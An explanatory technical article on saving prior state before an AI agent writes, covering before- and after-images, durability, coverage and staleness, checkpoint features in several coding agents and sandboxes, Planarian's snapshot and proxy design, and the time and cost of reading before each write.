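# Costs and consistency problems of saving prior state before an AI agent writes

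## What it means to save prior state before a write

Saving prior state before a write means copying the data a program is about to change, so that someone can restore it if the change turns out to be a mistake. Databases have done this for decades. The technique now matters for AI agents too, because an agent can make dozens of changes before a person looks at the first one. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or updating a customer record. Saving a copy takes time and storage space. The copy can also be wrong, for instance because something else changed the data after it was copied but before the agent wrote to it.

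### How an agent acts

A language model produces text and nothing else, so other software has to act on that text before anything changes. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the division of labour: the developer lists the available operations, the model emits a structured request for one of them, and the developer's code runs it. Such a request is a tool call. The program around the model that runs tool calls and returns their results is the harness. One round goes like this:

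1. The harness sends the model the user's request and the list of tools.
2. The model returns either a final answer or one or more tool calls, each with a tool name and arguments.
3. The harness runs each call (a file edit, say, or a database query) and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the longer conversation back to the model, and the loop repeats until a response contains no tool call.

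*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The conversation is a list of items (instructions, user messages, tool calls, results), and the harness resends the whole list with every request. A single user message can trigger hundreds of tool calls.

The harness can save prior state between steps 2 and 3, after it receives the request and before it runs it. This isn't possible with some tools. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, for example, so the developer's application usually receives the call together with its finished result.

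### Why deleting a step does not undo it

Since the conversation is only a list, a harness can drop the last ten items and send the model the shorter list. The model then generates its next response as though those ten steps had never happened, but the files and database rows stay as the steps left them.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into epistemic state and world state. The epistemic state is the agent's context and accumulated information, which can always be rolled back by truncating the context. The world state consists of the changes the agent has made to its environment, and how far it can be rolled back depends on the action. If the agent has sent an email, removing the tool call takes it out of the next prompt, but the email stays in the recipient's inbox.

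The coding agents Cline and Anthropic's Claude Code reflect this split by letting users restore the conversation, the code, or both. Restoring only the conversation can leave edits on disk that the model has no record of, while restoring only the files can leave a conversation that refers to edits that no longer exist. To avoid these mismatches, the system in *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together.

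*Safe to Resume?* (2026) notes that restoring a saved copy of an agent does not generally restore remote services, payment systems, mailboxes or databases, which it places outside the agent system. If an agent created a local file and also updated a remote database, a rollback has to undo both. *Planarian* (2026) uses this case to argue for managing local and remote state as one.

### Before-images and after-images

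A before-image is a copy of the data that a write is about to change, kept so that the change can be reversed. An after-image records the data as the write left it. Both terms come from databases, where Elmasri and Navathe (2016) define them as the old and new values of a data item. In an example from Stanford's *UNDO and REDO*, a booking system changes the buyer of seat 42 from ab12 to zx198 and logs both values. Undoing the change writes ab12 back, and redoing it after a crash writes zx198 again.

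An agent's harness needs the before-image to contain the old data in full, because a restore writes that data back. It uses the after-image mostly for comparison, so a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) or a list of the affected keys is often enough. When the write creates something new, the before-image only records that nothing was there, and restoring means deleting what the write created.

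The alternative to a before-image is a log of commands. *ARIES*, a 1992 paper on database recovery by Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, contrasts records that hold the old and new values with records of an operation, such as "add 5 to field 3 of record 15". Reversing that operation means running its inverse, which subtracts 5. A harness's list of tool calls is already a kind of command log, but many commands have no inverse that can be worked out from their text. For example, "set the mode to fast" does not contain the old mode. A before-image needs no inverse, but the harness has to read and store the old data.

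### Capture, write, restore

Saving prior state means capturing the before-image, carrying out the write and restoring the before-image if necessary. SQLite, a database engine that keeps a whole database in one ordinary file, does this in its rollback mode. It copies the original content of every page (a fixed-size block of the file) it is about to change into a separate file, the rollback journal, along with the page numbers and the original size of the database. It forces the journal to disk before changing the database file, then forces those changes to disk and deletes the journal. If the power fails partway, the next process to open the database finds the leftover journal, copies the old pages back and truncates the file to its original size.

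Deleting the journal makes the change permanent. SQLite keeps its before-images only long enough to recover from a crash, but an agent's user tends to discover a mistake later. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports this problem with an SQLite tool for agents. The tool made each update permanent before its call returned, so there was no open transaction for a later rollback command to undo. To reverse such an edit, a harness needs its own before-image.

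Anthropic's software kit for building agents backs up a file before the agent's editing tools modify it. A later rewind restores the modified files and deletes the ones the agent created. The backup must come first because nobody can make it after the edit. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, makes the general point that a system cannot roll back even in principle if it does not record the means of reversal when it acts.

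### Three conditions for a correct restore

Take a configuration file with two lines:

```
port = 8080
mode = safe
```

An agent's tool call changes two settings in a file to `port = 9090` and `mode = fast`. The user asks for the old file back. Whether the restore works depends on durability, coverage and equality.

Durability means that the before-image is on lasting storage before the write begins. If the harness holds its copy only in memory and the power fails after the first new line has reached the disk, the file reads `port = 9090`, `mode = safe`, a combination nobody chose, and the copy needed to repair it is lost. Databases prevent this with the write-ahead rule. As Mohan and colleagues state it, a system may not overwrite the stored version of a page until at least the undo part of the log record is on stable storage, which survives a system failure.

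An ordinary save does not satisfy the rule, because an operating system can report a write as finished while the data are still in memory, and it can carry out writes in a different order from the one requested. SQLite therefore flushes its journal, which means it waits until the operating system confirms that the data are on disk. By default it flushes twice, first for the saved pages and then for a page count in the journal's header. The count stays at zero until the pages are on disk, so if a crash interrupts the capture, recovery restores nothing from the journal. Otherwise, recovery could copy garbage into a healthy database. Flushing the journal and the database takes up most of the time of a commit.

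If an agent runs a command that deletes a directory, it also deletes any before-image stored there, a hazard that databases rarely face. Waghmare and Sufi require the harness to confirm the capture before it makes the call. If the capture fails, the action no longer counts as restorable. When they simulated a failed capture on four test files, their setup withheld the edit each time.

Coverage means that the image includes everything the write changes. If the harness saves only the `mode` line because the user asked about that line, the restore produces `port = 9090`, `mode = safe`, the same broken mixture as before, but without a power cut. The extent of a write is easy to underestimate. A disk rewrites a whole sector at a time, and a sector may hold several database pages, so SQLite saves all the pages in the sector even when only one of them changes. Otherwise, an interrupted write could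 damage a neighbouring page that has no image.

The gaps are larger with agents. Anthropic's file backups cover changes made by its own editing tools, and a rewind does not reverse what a shell command did to a file unless one of those tools had also modified that file. Waghmare and Sufi found a subtler gap in the version-control system Git. Its documented way to undo a commit, a soft reset, restored everything they measured in ordinary cases. In both test cases where the commit had completed a pending merge, the reset restored the branch, the staged changes and the files, but lost the markers that record a merge in progress. Comparing only the files would not have revealed this loss.

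Equality means that the image matches the state the write replaced. Suppose the harness copies the file while it contains `port = 8080`, a colleague changes the port to 8443, and the agent then writes to the file. The write replaced `port = 8443`, but a restore puts back `port = 8080`, so the colleague's change is lost. No error appears, because the image is durable and complete. An image that is out of date in this way is called a stale before-image.

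SQLite avoids this race by taking a reserved lock before it fills the journal. Only one process can hold this lock at a time, so no other process can change a page between the copy and the write. The database file also has a counter that increases with each change. When a process reacquires a lock, it compares the counter with the value it saved earlier and discards its cached pages if the two differ. A harness that edits ordinary files or calls remote services often has no such lock, so it needs other defences.

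An image that meets all three conditions can still do damage if someone edits the data after the agent's write. Waghmare and Sufi tried this on four small text files with three ways of restoring:

- Putting back the whole saved file erased the later edit in all four, whether the edit was in a separate paragraph or on the same line as the agent's.
- A guard first checked that the file was still as the agent had left it. It found a difference, declined to restore, and so preserved the later work.
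- A three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to separate the two edits, removed the agent's change and kept the later one when they were in separate paragraphs. On the same line it left the file alone.

The harness must keep an after-image, a record of what the agent's write left behind, so that the guard's check can distinguish the agent's change from a colleague's. The same check worked on a database row, where the reverse update took effect only if the row had not changed since the agent's write. These tests were small and synthetic, and the other edits always came after the agent's, so simultaneous writes remain untested.

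A saved copy cannot remove every obstacle to an exact restoration. Waghmare and Sufi also require that the agent has the authority to write the old state back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state.

### An example session

The conditions are easy to meet for a two-line file and much harder to meet for other targets. In a hypothetical session, an agent makes 60 writes to five targets. Twenty are small edits to a database file, twenty are rewrites of a large stored object, and the other twenty go to the remaining three targets.

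- **An 8 KB configuration file.** Copying it is trivial, but a shell command can change it without going through the editing tools that trigger the copy.
- **A 2 GB SQLite file, with 20 small edits.** Each edit alters a few pages, while a plain copy duplicates the whole file unless the filesystem can share unchanged blocks between versions (copy-on-write).
- **A 5 GB object in a bucket, with 20 rewrites.** A bucket is a container in a cloud storage service, and since each rewrite replaces the entire object, each before-image is as large as the object itself.
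- **A row in PostgreSQL, a database server, that colleagues also edit.** The row is tiny, but the saved value may be out of date by the time the agent writes, and restoring it later may erase a colleague's work.
- **A secret, such as a password, held by a hosted service.** The service accepts a new value and does not reveal the old one, so the harness has nothing to copy.

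## Choosing which files, processes and services to capture together

Most products that let a user undo an agent's work capture state at one of three scopes. The narrowest copies a single file just before an editing tool changes it. A wider scope records the whole working directory in a Git repository separate from the project's own. The widest takes a snapshot of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's commands run. A snapshot captures many files, processes or records as they stood at one moment so that they can be restored. A wider scope can still miss files that a narrower one would save, and none of the three captures the state of a remote service.

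### Copying a file before an edit tool changes it

In Claude Code and Anthropic's software kit for building agents, three tools trigger a backup: Write, Edit and NotebookEdit (for Jupyter notebooks). The tools back up individual files, but each prompt has only one restore point. If one prompt leads to twenty edits, rewinding to that prompt undoes all twenty.

Shell commands don't trigger a backup, so when a shell command and an editing tool both change a file, the result of a rewind depends on which one changed it first. If the shell command ran before the first tool edit, the backup should already contain the command's change, and that change would survive the rewind.

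The main agent can start a subagent to do part of a task, and the subagent can use the same editing tools. According to Anthropic, a rewind in Claude Code normally does not undo a subagent's edits. The exception is a forked skill (a reusable set of instructions that Claude Code runs in a separate context) that runs in the foreground, during the main agent's turn. But forked skills run in the background by default, and their edits then stay on disk until someone reverts them with Git.

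A rewind also skips symbolic links and hard links, which let one file appear under several paths. It therefore does not restore settings files that a dotfile manager links into a project. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.216, a rewind wrote and deleted through such links, so it could change a file outside the project. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* lists two further limits: a rewind does not undo the creation, moving or deletion of directories, and the backups do not cover remote or network files.

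Claude Code keeps backups for only the 100 most recent restore points in a session, and by default it deletes a session's backups about 30 days after saving the last one.

### Recording the working directory in a separate Git repository

Git can compare a directory with an earlier record of it, so the harness can capture changes without tracking which tool made them. Edits made by a shell command appear in the next capture like any others. Docker Agent, Docker's program for running AI agents, and Kilo Code, a coding agent, both use a second Git repository outside the project, which leaves the project's own history unchanged. Each capture is a tree object, Git's record of file names and the contents they point to.

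Docker's *Snapshots* describes captures at the boundaries of a turn, and Docker's *Hooks* defines a turn as one model call. The response to a single prompt can therefore have many restore points. The user can undo the latest change, pick an older snapshot from a list, or return to the state before the agent started.

Kilo Code's *Checkpoints* describes a similar schedule, with one snapshot before each model call and another after its tool calls have run. However, the interface only lets the user return to the point just before one of their own messages, not to the intermediate states Kilo recorded while the agent was answering. When the user reverts, Kilo first looks up which files changed after the chosen point. It then takes a snapshot of the current files so that the user can undo the revert. Finally, it restores the earlier version of each changed file and deletes the files the agent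 created.

Kilo and Docker Agent take no snapshots if the project is not in a Git repository. They also skip files covered by the project's ignore rules, which list what Git should leave out of version control. These files often include downloaded packages, build output and `.env` files, which tend to hold settings and passwords. If the rules cover the 8 KB configuration file in the example session, neither product saves it, but Claude Code's narrower method saves it whenever an editing tool changes it.

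Size limits also keep some files out of snapshots. Docker leaves out newly added files over 2 MiB. OpenCode, another coding agent, applies the same limit to files not yet tracked in Git. Hermes, a general-purpose agent examined in *Safe to Resume?*, leaves out files over 10 MB. The 2 GB SQLite file would normally be missing from all three.

Docker and OpenCode capture only the agent's working directory, which may be a subdirectory of the repository, so they can miss changes elsewhere in the repository. OpenCode does not capture changes to Git's own metadata. Docker's restore never moves the project's current branch, so if an agent commits a bad edit, Docker's undo can restore the file, but the commit stays in the project's history.

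Other agents use different triggers. Hermes takes a snapshot just before a file-writing tool runs, or before a shell command it recognises as destructive, at most once per directory in each conversation turn. A destructive command that Hermes does not recognise does not trigger a snapshot. Cline takes snapshots after file edits and terminal commands, and includes files that the project's repository does not track.

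A reviewer should also check what happens when a capture fails. Docker runs its snapshots through hooks, commands that run at set points in the agent's loop. A hook at the start of a turn cannot block the agent. If it fails, the default is only a warning, and the write goes ahead without a before-image.

Developers can instead trigger the snapshot from the event before each tool call, where a failed snapshot blocks the call by default. But Docker skips that event for calls it approves automatically, so an agent running without human approval could make changes without a snapshot.

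Restoring can also leave some changes in place. OpenCode restores only the files it can attribute to steps that finished cleanly, so changes from a step that crashed halfway may remain. Kilo's hourly clean-up can delete snapshots older than seven days even if a session still refers to them. If Kilo has no snapshot for a revert, it rewinds only the conversation and warns the user that the file changes are still on disk.

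### Taking a snapshot of the whole sandbox

E2B, which rents out cloud sandboxes for agents, captures a sandbox's files and memory together, including its running processes. The snapshot includes changes made by any tool or command, even to files that Git ignores. But the developer's program has to request each snapshot, so a change made since the last request has no restore point of its own.

E2B briefly pauses the sandbox during the capture, which drops active connections such as terminal sessions. To restore, the program starts a new sandbox from the snapshot. The original keeps running, so the harness has to shut it down if the goal is a rollback rather than a second copy.

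E2B's *filesystem only snapshots* describes a smaller, faster kind of snapshot that leaves out memory. A sandbox started from one takes several seconds to reboot from disk, and none of the old processes survive. *DeltaBox* (2026) criticises files-only methods for forcing an agent to restart in this way.

Saving the files alone is sometimes enough. *TenonAgent* (2026) sets out when a system can safely discard a sandbox between actions and rebuild it later:

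- The agent's conversation and progress are stored outside the sandbox.
- Each action runs as a new process, and no later action depends on a background process, open connection, interactive shell or interpreter left by an earlier one.
- Everything that must survive is in designated directories.
- The current action and every process it started have ended, and the controller has recorded their results.

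If an agent starts a server that later steps need, the second condition is no longer met, so TenonAgent keeps the sandbox running. Another harness could take a full snapshot, including memory, at that point.

A harness can start with file backups if every write goes through its editing tools, and move to a Git repository once the agent uses the shell. It can also capture process memory when a process has to keep running after a tool call ends. With Git, ignored and oversized files need separate copies. In the example session, a sandbox snapshot would include the configuration file and the SQLite database if both are inside the sandbox. The object in the bucket, the PostgreSQL row and the hosted secret are outside it, so they have to be saved by other methods.

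### A short test for gaps

Product rules change between versions, so a builder should test the one in use. The test below changes one file with an editing tool, one with a shell command and one with a background process. Run the first two lines in an empty Git repository set aside for testing:

```
for f in edit shell loop; do echo one > $f.txt; done
sha256sum *.txt > ../before.sha
```

The second line stores a hash of each file outside the working directory. When testing a sandbox, copy that list out of the sandbox and take a snapshot now. Then ask the agent, in one prompt, to change `edit.txt` with its editing tool and to run these two commands:

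```
echo two > shell.txt
nohup sh -c 'while sleep 1; do date >> loop.txt; done' >/dev/null 2>&1 &
```

Restore to the point before the prompt, using the product's own command. In Docker Agent this means choosing the original state from the snapshot list, because a single undo may go back only one model call. Then run `sha256sum -c ../before.sha`, wait ten seconds and run it again. The documented rules lead to these expectations:

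| File | Backups by edit tools | Separate Git repository | Sandbox snapshot with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| `edit.txt` | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| `shell.txt` | Still changed | Restored | Restored |
| `loop.txt` | Still changed | May be restored, then changes again | Restored and stable |

The second check matters for `loop.txt` because a Git-based restore puts files back but leaves the background process running, so the file soon changes again. Kilo's result also depends on timing, because Kilo restores only files it recorded as changed during a step, and the process can write between steps. The process does not exist in the restored sandbox because it started after the snapshot.

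The hash list covers only the three original files, so finding any new files the restore left behind also requires comparing directory listings. The test is worth repeating with an ignored file, a 3 MiB file, a linked file, a file outside the working directory and an edit by a subagent. To check whether memory survives, the tester can start a process before the capture and see whether it is running after the restore.

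### When the restored parts disagree

A restore can return every file correctly and still leave a system that does not work. Suppose the agent changes the port in a server's configuration file from 8080 to 9090 and restarts the server, and the user then restores the file. The server read the file when it started, so it keeps using port 9090. Other programs that read the restored file look for the server on port 8080 and don't find it, and the server switches to 8080 without warning the next time it restarts.

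The harness also needs to capture a process's memory and files at the same moment. For example, a process might copy rows into a file and keep a count in memory. If the harness saves the memory at row 500 and the file a second later, at row 520, the restored process will write rows 501 to 520 again.

Restoring local files can also leave them inconsistent with remote services. In an example from *Planarian*, an agent cleans records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring only the local files removes the report or brings back an older version, while the updates remain in the database.

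*Safe to Resume?* measured how often such disagreements arise by running 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, restoring one randomly chosen restore point per run, and counting mismatches that could change the outcome of the task. The restored parts came from incompatible points in the run in 240 of the 347 runs with Hermes and 249 of the 347 with Cline. Hermes restores the chosen files but rolls back only the latest turn of the conversation, and Cline can restore files and task history separately.

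E2B had no such mismatches inside the sandbox, which is good evidence for capturing files and memory together. However, the researchers took an E2B snapshot after every tool call, which E2B does not do by itself. In 55 of E2B's 241 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the restored state also depended on something outside the sandbox that had since changed. Language-model agents first analyzed all the runs. The researchers then checked the results by hand and found no errors in either of these two categories.

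### Capturing everything at one moment

*Planarian* describes a system meant to keep local files, processes and remote changes consistent with each other. The system runs the agent's commands in a container, a kind of sandbox that isolates processes and their view of the filesystem. It sends calls to remote services through a proxy, a program that sits between the harness and the service and keeps a numbered log of the calls.

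For each call, the proxy also records a compensating action, an operation that counteracts the original one. With a database, for instance, it saves the old rows so it can write them back. It rejects any request it cannot reverse.

A snapshot proceeds as follows:

1. **Wait for calls in flight.** The system takes an exclusive lock. Commands and remote calls that have already started can finish, but new ones have to wait.
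2. **Freeze the processes.** Background processes can keep writing after the last tool call has returned, so the system stops every process in the container from running.
3. **Capture memory and files.** A tool called CRIU saves the memory and other state of the processes, and the ZFS filesystem takes a snapshot of the files. Both describe the same moment, because nothing in the container can run between the two captures.
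4. **Record the position in the remote-call log.** The remote service does not have to make a copy. The position tells the system which later calls it must reverse to get back to this point.
5. **Commit the snapshot if every capture succeeded.** If one fails, the system marks the snapshot as pending and does not accept it as a restore point. The processes resume once all the captures have finished.

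Each step prevents a problem that the others do not. In the row-copying example, if the copying process ran in the background, waiting for tool calls would not help, but the freeze would. The commit rule keeps incomplete captures out of the list of restore points, because a user might choose one months later without knowing that its memory or files are missing.

Planarian rolls back in a fixed order:

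1. It stops the container.
2. It runs the compensating actions for every remote call after the recorded position, starting with the most recent.
3. It restores the files.
4. It restores the processes from the saved memory.

The reverse order in step 2 matters when calls build on each other. If an agent created a database row and then changed it twice, the system has to undo both changes before deleting the row. Processes start last because one that started earlier could read a file the system had not yet restored, or send a new request to the database during the clean-up.

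Planarian leaves the agent's conversation in place after a rollback and gives the harness a notice to add to it. The notice describes the restored state and the results of earlier attempts, so the model has a record of which changes are gone. If the harness deleted the history instead, the model could repeat the mistake that led to the rollback.

Planarian can also start a second sandbox from an old snapshot so an agent can try two approaches at once. But the remote service usually has only one copy of its data, so the second sandbox's writes would interfere with the first's. Planarian therefore blocks the second sandbox from using the proxy unless the service supports separate branches.

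### What the snapshots cost, and what they assume

In tests by Planarian's developers, taking a snapshot after every tool call and rolling back at the end made nine system-administration tasks from Terminal-Bench take about 1% longer than with no snapshots. Sixteen build and configuration tasks from DevOps-Gym, a benchmark of software operations work, took less than 3% longer. Full snapshots, which export all the processes' memory and the changed files each time, added 20% on the Terminal-Bench tasks and 59% on the DevOps-Gym tasks.

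These figures come from replays. The developers recorded the tool calls of an agent running one model, GPT-5.6-luna, and ran the same calls on each system, because a model may act differently each time. This makes the comparison fair, but it does not measure how a live agent would behave.

The low percentages also depend on the model being slow. Planarian takes its snapshots while the harness waits for the model's next response, so much of the work adds no delay. In a separate experiment, the agent explored many alternative paths through nine Terminal-Bench tasks. Full snapshots took ten times as long as Planarian's, but the whole run was only 9% slower because most of the extra time overlapped with model calls. A faster model would leave less time for this overlap. Most of the Terminal-Bench tasks also used the filesystem lightly, so the 1% figure may not apply to an agent that keeps rewriting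 large files.

The developers also assume that no other tenant (another customer or user sharing the service) affects the remote state that the agent reads or changes. Planarian can freeze its own container but not someone else's database, so it takes snapshots between tool calls and relies on the remote data staying the same while no call is running.

That holds for a test database used by one agent, but not for the shared PostgreSQL row in the example session, because the proxy's log doesn't record colleagues' edits.

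The same problem arises if the agent bypasses the proxy, for example by running a database client from the shell. The change reaches the database, but the proxy never receives the request and so has no compensating action for it. Builders who use this design have to block the container's direct network access to the services the proxy protects.

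## Estimating the cost of reading before every write

An agent can set a customer's status to "closed" without reading the record first, which is called a blind write. Saving a before-image turns this one request into two, a read followed by a write. An agent that makes a few dozen changes, with several seconds of model output between them, barely slows down. A script that updates thousands of records in a row can take twice as long.

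### What the extra read costs

The harness sends the read, waits for the reply, stores the copy and then sends the write. If a round trip to the service takes 100 ms, the read delays the write by at least 100 ms.

The server also has to find the old record, and how much work that takes depends on how it stores data. Many databases use a B-tree, which keeps records in sorted pages. Changing a record means loading its page anyway, so reading it first adds little work. A log-structured merge tree collects new values in memory and merges them into files on disk later. In WiredTiger, a storage engine that offers this structure, a blind write, which doesn't read the old value, can run entirely in memory. Reading the old value first may require a disk read, which can take longer than the write itself.

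Hosted services often limit how many requests a client may send per second, and reads may count towards the limit. Some services also charge for reads. DynamoDB, Amazon's hosted database, measures reads in units. According to AWS's *DynamoDB read and write operations*, reading an item of up to 4 KB takes one unit if the read is strongly consistent, half a unit if it is eventually consistent, and two units if it is inside a transaction. Larger items need more units, and sizes round up to the next 4 KB. A write takes one write unit per 1 KB, so a strongly consistent read of a 4 KB item before rewriting it adds one read unit to the four write units.

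DynamoDB's basic read is eventually consistent by default, and AWS explains that only a strongly consistent read is sure to return the latest version. A harness that keeps the default to save half a unit may therefore store a before-image that is already out of date. According to AWS, reading an item that does not exist also uses read capacity, so the harness incurs the read cost even when the agent is about to create a new item.

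### A formula for the added time

The time that captures add to a session is:

```
added time = number of writes × capture time − overlap with model inference
```

Inference here means the time the model spends generating a response. Capture time runs from the start of the read until the before-image is saved to durable storage.

If each of the 60 writes in the example session takes 100 ms and follows 5 s of inference, the session takes 60 × 5.1 s, or 306 s, without captures. If each capture also takes 100 ms and none overlaps with inference, the captures add 6 s, or about 2%. The 100 ms figure is plausible for the configuration file and the PostgreSQL row, but copying the 2 GB database file or the 5 GB object takes much longer.

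The assumed timings are close to those of a typical step in real use. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. The median inference took 5.7 s and the median tool call 0.3 s. The averages were higher, at 13.2 s and 18.4 s, because a few calls were very slow. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of total tool-call time.

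Capture times may be just as uneven, so a builder should use the average in the formula, not the median. If 57 captures take 100 ms each and three take 10 s each, multiplying the median of 100 ms by 60 captures gives 6 s, but the actual total is 35.7 s.

The percentage also depends on what else the agent does, which varies widely between studies. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026), Yuan, Nayak and colleagues ran Claude Code with two open-weight models. Tools took up to 28.7% of the time on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks that involves a lot of web access. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), the model accounted for only 40–45% of the time per task, and starting the container and the agent took 31–48%. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that work outside the model dominated in half of the ten applications it examined. A long build or a slow start makes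 the captures a smaller percentage of the total time without making them any faster, so it helps to estimate their time in seconds too.

The estimates so far apply only if the harness performs the read itself. If the model has to request each read as a separate tool call, every capture needs another model response. Sixty extra rounds of 5.1 s would double the session from 306 s to 612 s. The provider would also charge for the accumulated conversation at each extra step. Zhu and colleagues estimate an average of $0.11 per step at list prices, or $6.60 for 60 steps.

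### When inference can hide a capture

A capture that starts as soon as a tool call ends can run while the harness waits for the model's next response. It adds time only if it takes longer than the model's inference, and then it adds only the difference. With 5 s of inference, a 3 s capture adds nothing and a 7 s capture adds 2 s.

*Planarian* relies on this overlap. If the model's response arrives before a snapshot is finished, the next tool call waits.

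The overlap is possible because a snapshot covers the whole sandbox, whatever the agent changes next. A harness that reads a single record can't start until that record has been identified. In the usual agent loop, as *SPORK* (2026) describes it, the model reasons first and then emits a tool call, so the target becomes known only near the end of inference. The 6 s estimate for the example session therefore assumes no overlap.

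Some overlap may still be possible. If the harness receives the model's output as a stream, it can start copying a file once its path arrives, while the model is still generating the new contents. It could also read likely targets in advance, but that leaves more time for someone else to change them before the agent writes.

When a response contains several tool calls, there is less room for overlap because no inference runs between one call and the next. Zhu and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 tool calls per response, so responses with several calls are fairly uncommon in coding sessions.

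### Bulk jobs and expensive captures

A single tool call can also start a script that makes thousands of updates with no inference between them. If the service accepts ten requests a second, 10,000 updates take 1,000 s, or about 17 minutes. Reading each record first raises the total to 20,000 requests and 2,000 s.

Faster or parallel reads would not help here, because the service's rate limit determines how long the job takes. If the service had separate limits for reads and writes, the harness could read the next records while writing the current ones and finish in little more than 1,000 s.

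If the agent starts the job from the shell, the harness receives one command rather than 10,000 updates. Either the script or a proxy between the script and the service then has to read the prior state before each update.

Saving the prior state can also take a long time for a single write. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a framework for running several agents on shared systems, requires every tool to have three steps: `prepare` saves whatever a reversal will need immediately before the change, `exec` makes the change, and `reverse` can undo it. If the tool deletes a database, `prepare` has to export the database's structure and all its rows. The command is a few words long, but preparation time grows with the size of the database, so a builder can't estimate it from the command's length or usual speed.

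### How Planarian's proxy saves database rows

Planarian's proxy avoids a separate round trip by combining the read and the write in one database request. Agents can reach remote services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for external tools. The harness connects to the proxy as though it were the database's MCP server, and the proxy forwards the requests to the real one. The prototype handles SQL, the usual language for querying and changing databases. Another kind of service would need its own rules for rewriting requests.

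When a request arrives that the proxy can make reversible, it turns the one statement into three:

1. A new statement copies the rows that the agent's statement is about to affect. This is the before-image.
2. The agent's original statement runs.
3. Another new statement records the keys of the affected rows, which serve as the after-image.

For an update to late orders, the rewritten request might look like this (a simplified illustration, not Planarian's own code):

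```
BEGIN;
CREATE TABLE before_17 AS
  SELECT * FROM orders WHERE status = 'late';
UPDATE orders SET status = 'closed' WHERE status = 'late';
CREATE TABLE after_17 AS
  SELECT id FROM orders WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM before_17);
COMMIT;
```

The proxy reverses an update or a deletion by putting the saved rows back, and reverses an insertion by using the recorded keys to find and delete the new rows.

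The three statements form one transaction, so the database carries out all of them or none, and a crash cannot leave changed rows without a saved copy. The transaction does not by itself stop another client from changing the rows between two statements. The proxy adds the compensating action to its undo log only after the request has succeeded. If the proxy crashed in the brief gap between the two, the database would contain the change and the saved rows, but the log would have no entry for reversing the change.

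The proxy also handles one request at a time, so that the log records requests in the order they ran and a rollback can reverse them exactly. Requests that could otherwise run in parallel have to queue.

Planarian's developers measured the cost on 50 tasks from BIRD-Interact, a benchmark in which a model works on a database through SQL. They recorded an agent's requests to a PostgreSQL database and replayed them with and without Planarian. In the Planarian runs, the system took a snapshot after every request and later rolled back both the sandbox and the database. The results were:

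- Each database call took 1.3 times as long, counting the full round trip through MCP.
- The added SQL lengthened the whole run by less than 0.3%.
- All of Planarian's work together, including snapshots and rollback, lengthened the run by 3%.

The first two figures are the same extra work expressed as percentages of different totals. If making database calls 30% slower added less than 0.3% to the run time, those calls must have taken less than about 1% of the original time. Most of the 3% therefore came from the snapshots and rollbacks. Some snapshots could not overlap with inference because the harness sometimes sent several database requests in a row.

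The low total depends on this mix of work. If database calls took up half of a run, the same slowdown would add 15% to the running time, and in a bulk job that only made database calls it would add 30%. The slowdown could also be larger than 1.3 times. An update to a million rows has to copy a million rows first, and a service that cannot combine a read and a write in one request needs an extra round trip, which makes each change take twice as long if the read takes as long as the write.

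### Writes that return the old value

Some databases can return the old data in their reply to the write, so the harness doesn't need a separate read. In PostgreSQL 18, a statement can ask for both versions of the rows it changes:

```
UPDATE customers SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = 7
RETURNING old.*, new.*;
```

The reply contains the before-image and the after-image. According to PostgreSQL's *Returning Data from Modified Rows*, this works for insertions, updates, deletions and merges. The old values are normally empty for an insertion, but if the insertion updates an existing row instead (`ON CONFLICT DO UPDATE`), the old values are that row's previous contents. The harness can therefore tell whether it created a row or overwrote one. The reply covers only the table named in the statement. If deleting a customer automatically deletes that customer's orders from another table, the harness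 has to save the orders separately.

DynamoDB offers a similar option. According to AWS's *UpdateItem*, the `ALL_OLD` setting returns the whole item as it was before the update, and `UPDATED_OLD` returns only the old values of the attributes that changed. Neither uses read units, and the values are strongly consistent. The default setting returns nothing, so the harness has to request the old values with each update. If the service in the bulk job had such an option, the job would need no separate reads and would take 1,000 s again.

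The returned value is also the one the write replaced, so no other change can occur between a read and the write. However, the harness may receive the value only after the change has become permanent, which violates the write-ahead rule. If the harness crashes or loses its connection before storing the reply, it has no before-image.

Retries can also make the harness save the wrong prior state. If an update succeeds but the reply is lost, the harness may send the same update again. The second reply then gives the agent's new value as the old one. If the harness saves that value, a later restore changes nothing and reports no error.

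With PostgreSQL, the harness can avoid both problems by keeping the transaction open. It runs the update, stores the returned row and commits only once the copy is safe. If the harness crashes before the commit, the database cancels the update. This costs another round trip and keeps the row locked for longer. Alternatively, a single statement can make the change and save the old row in another table:

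```
WITH changed AS (
  UPDATE customers SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = 7
  RETURNING old.*
)
INSERT INTO before_images SELECT * FROM changed;
```

Here `before_images` is a table with the same columns as `customers`. The change and the copy succeed or fail together, in one round trip.

The harness cannot keep the transaction open if the tool between it and the database commits each update before returning, as the SQLite tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested did. With such a PostgreSQL tool, the single statement still works because the same commit saves both the change and the copy. A DynamoDB update is permanent by the time the old value arrives, so for data the user must not lose, it is safer to read the old value separately first.

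### Making fewer reads

If a service can return many records at once, the harness can fetch them in batches. With 100 records per read, the bulk job needs 100 reads and 10,000 writes, so it takes 1,010 s instead of 2,000 s, assuming the service counts a batch as one request. DynamoDB's `BatchGetItem`, for example, performs many single-item reads in one call, according to a copy of the AWS documentation on HexDocs, so it saves round trips but may not reduce read charges.

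Reading in batches also makes the copies older by the time the agent writes. At ten writes a second, the agent overwrites the last record in a batch of 100 about 10 seconds after the harness read it. If the harness read all 10,000 records at the start, its copy of the last record would be more than 16 minutes old when the agent overwrote that record.

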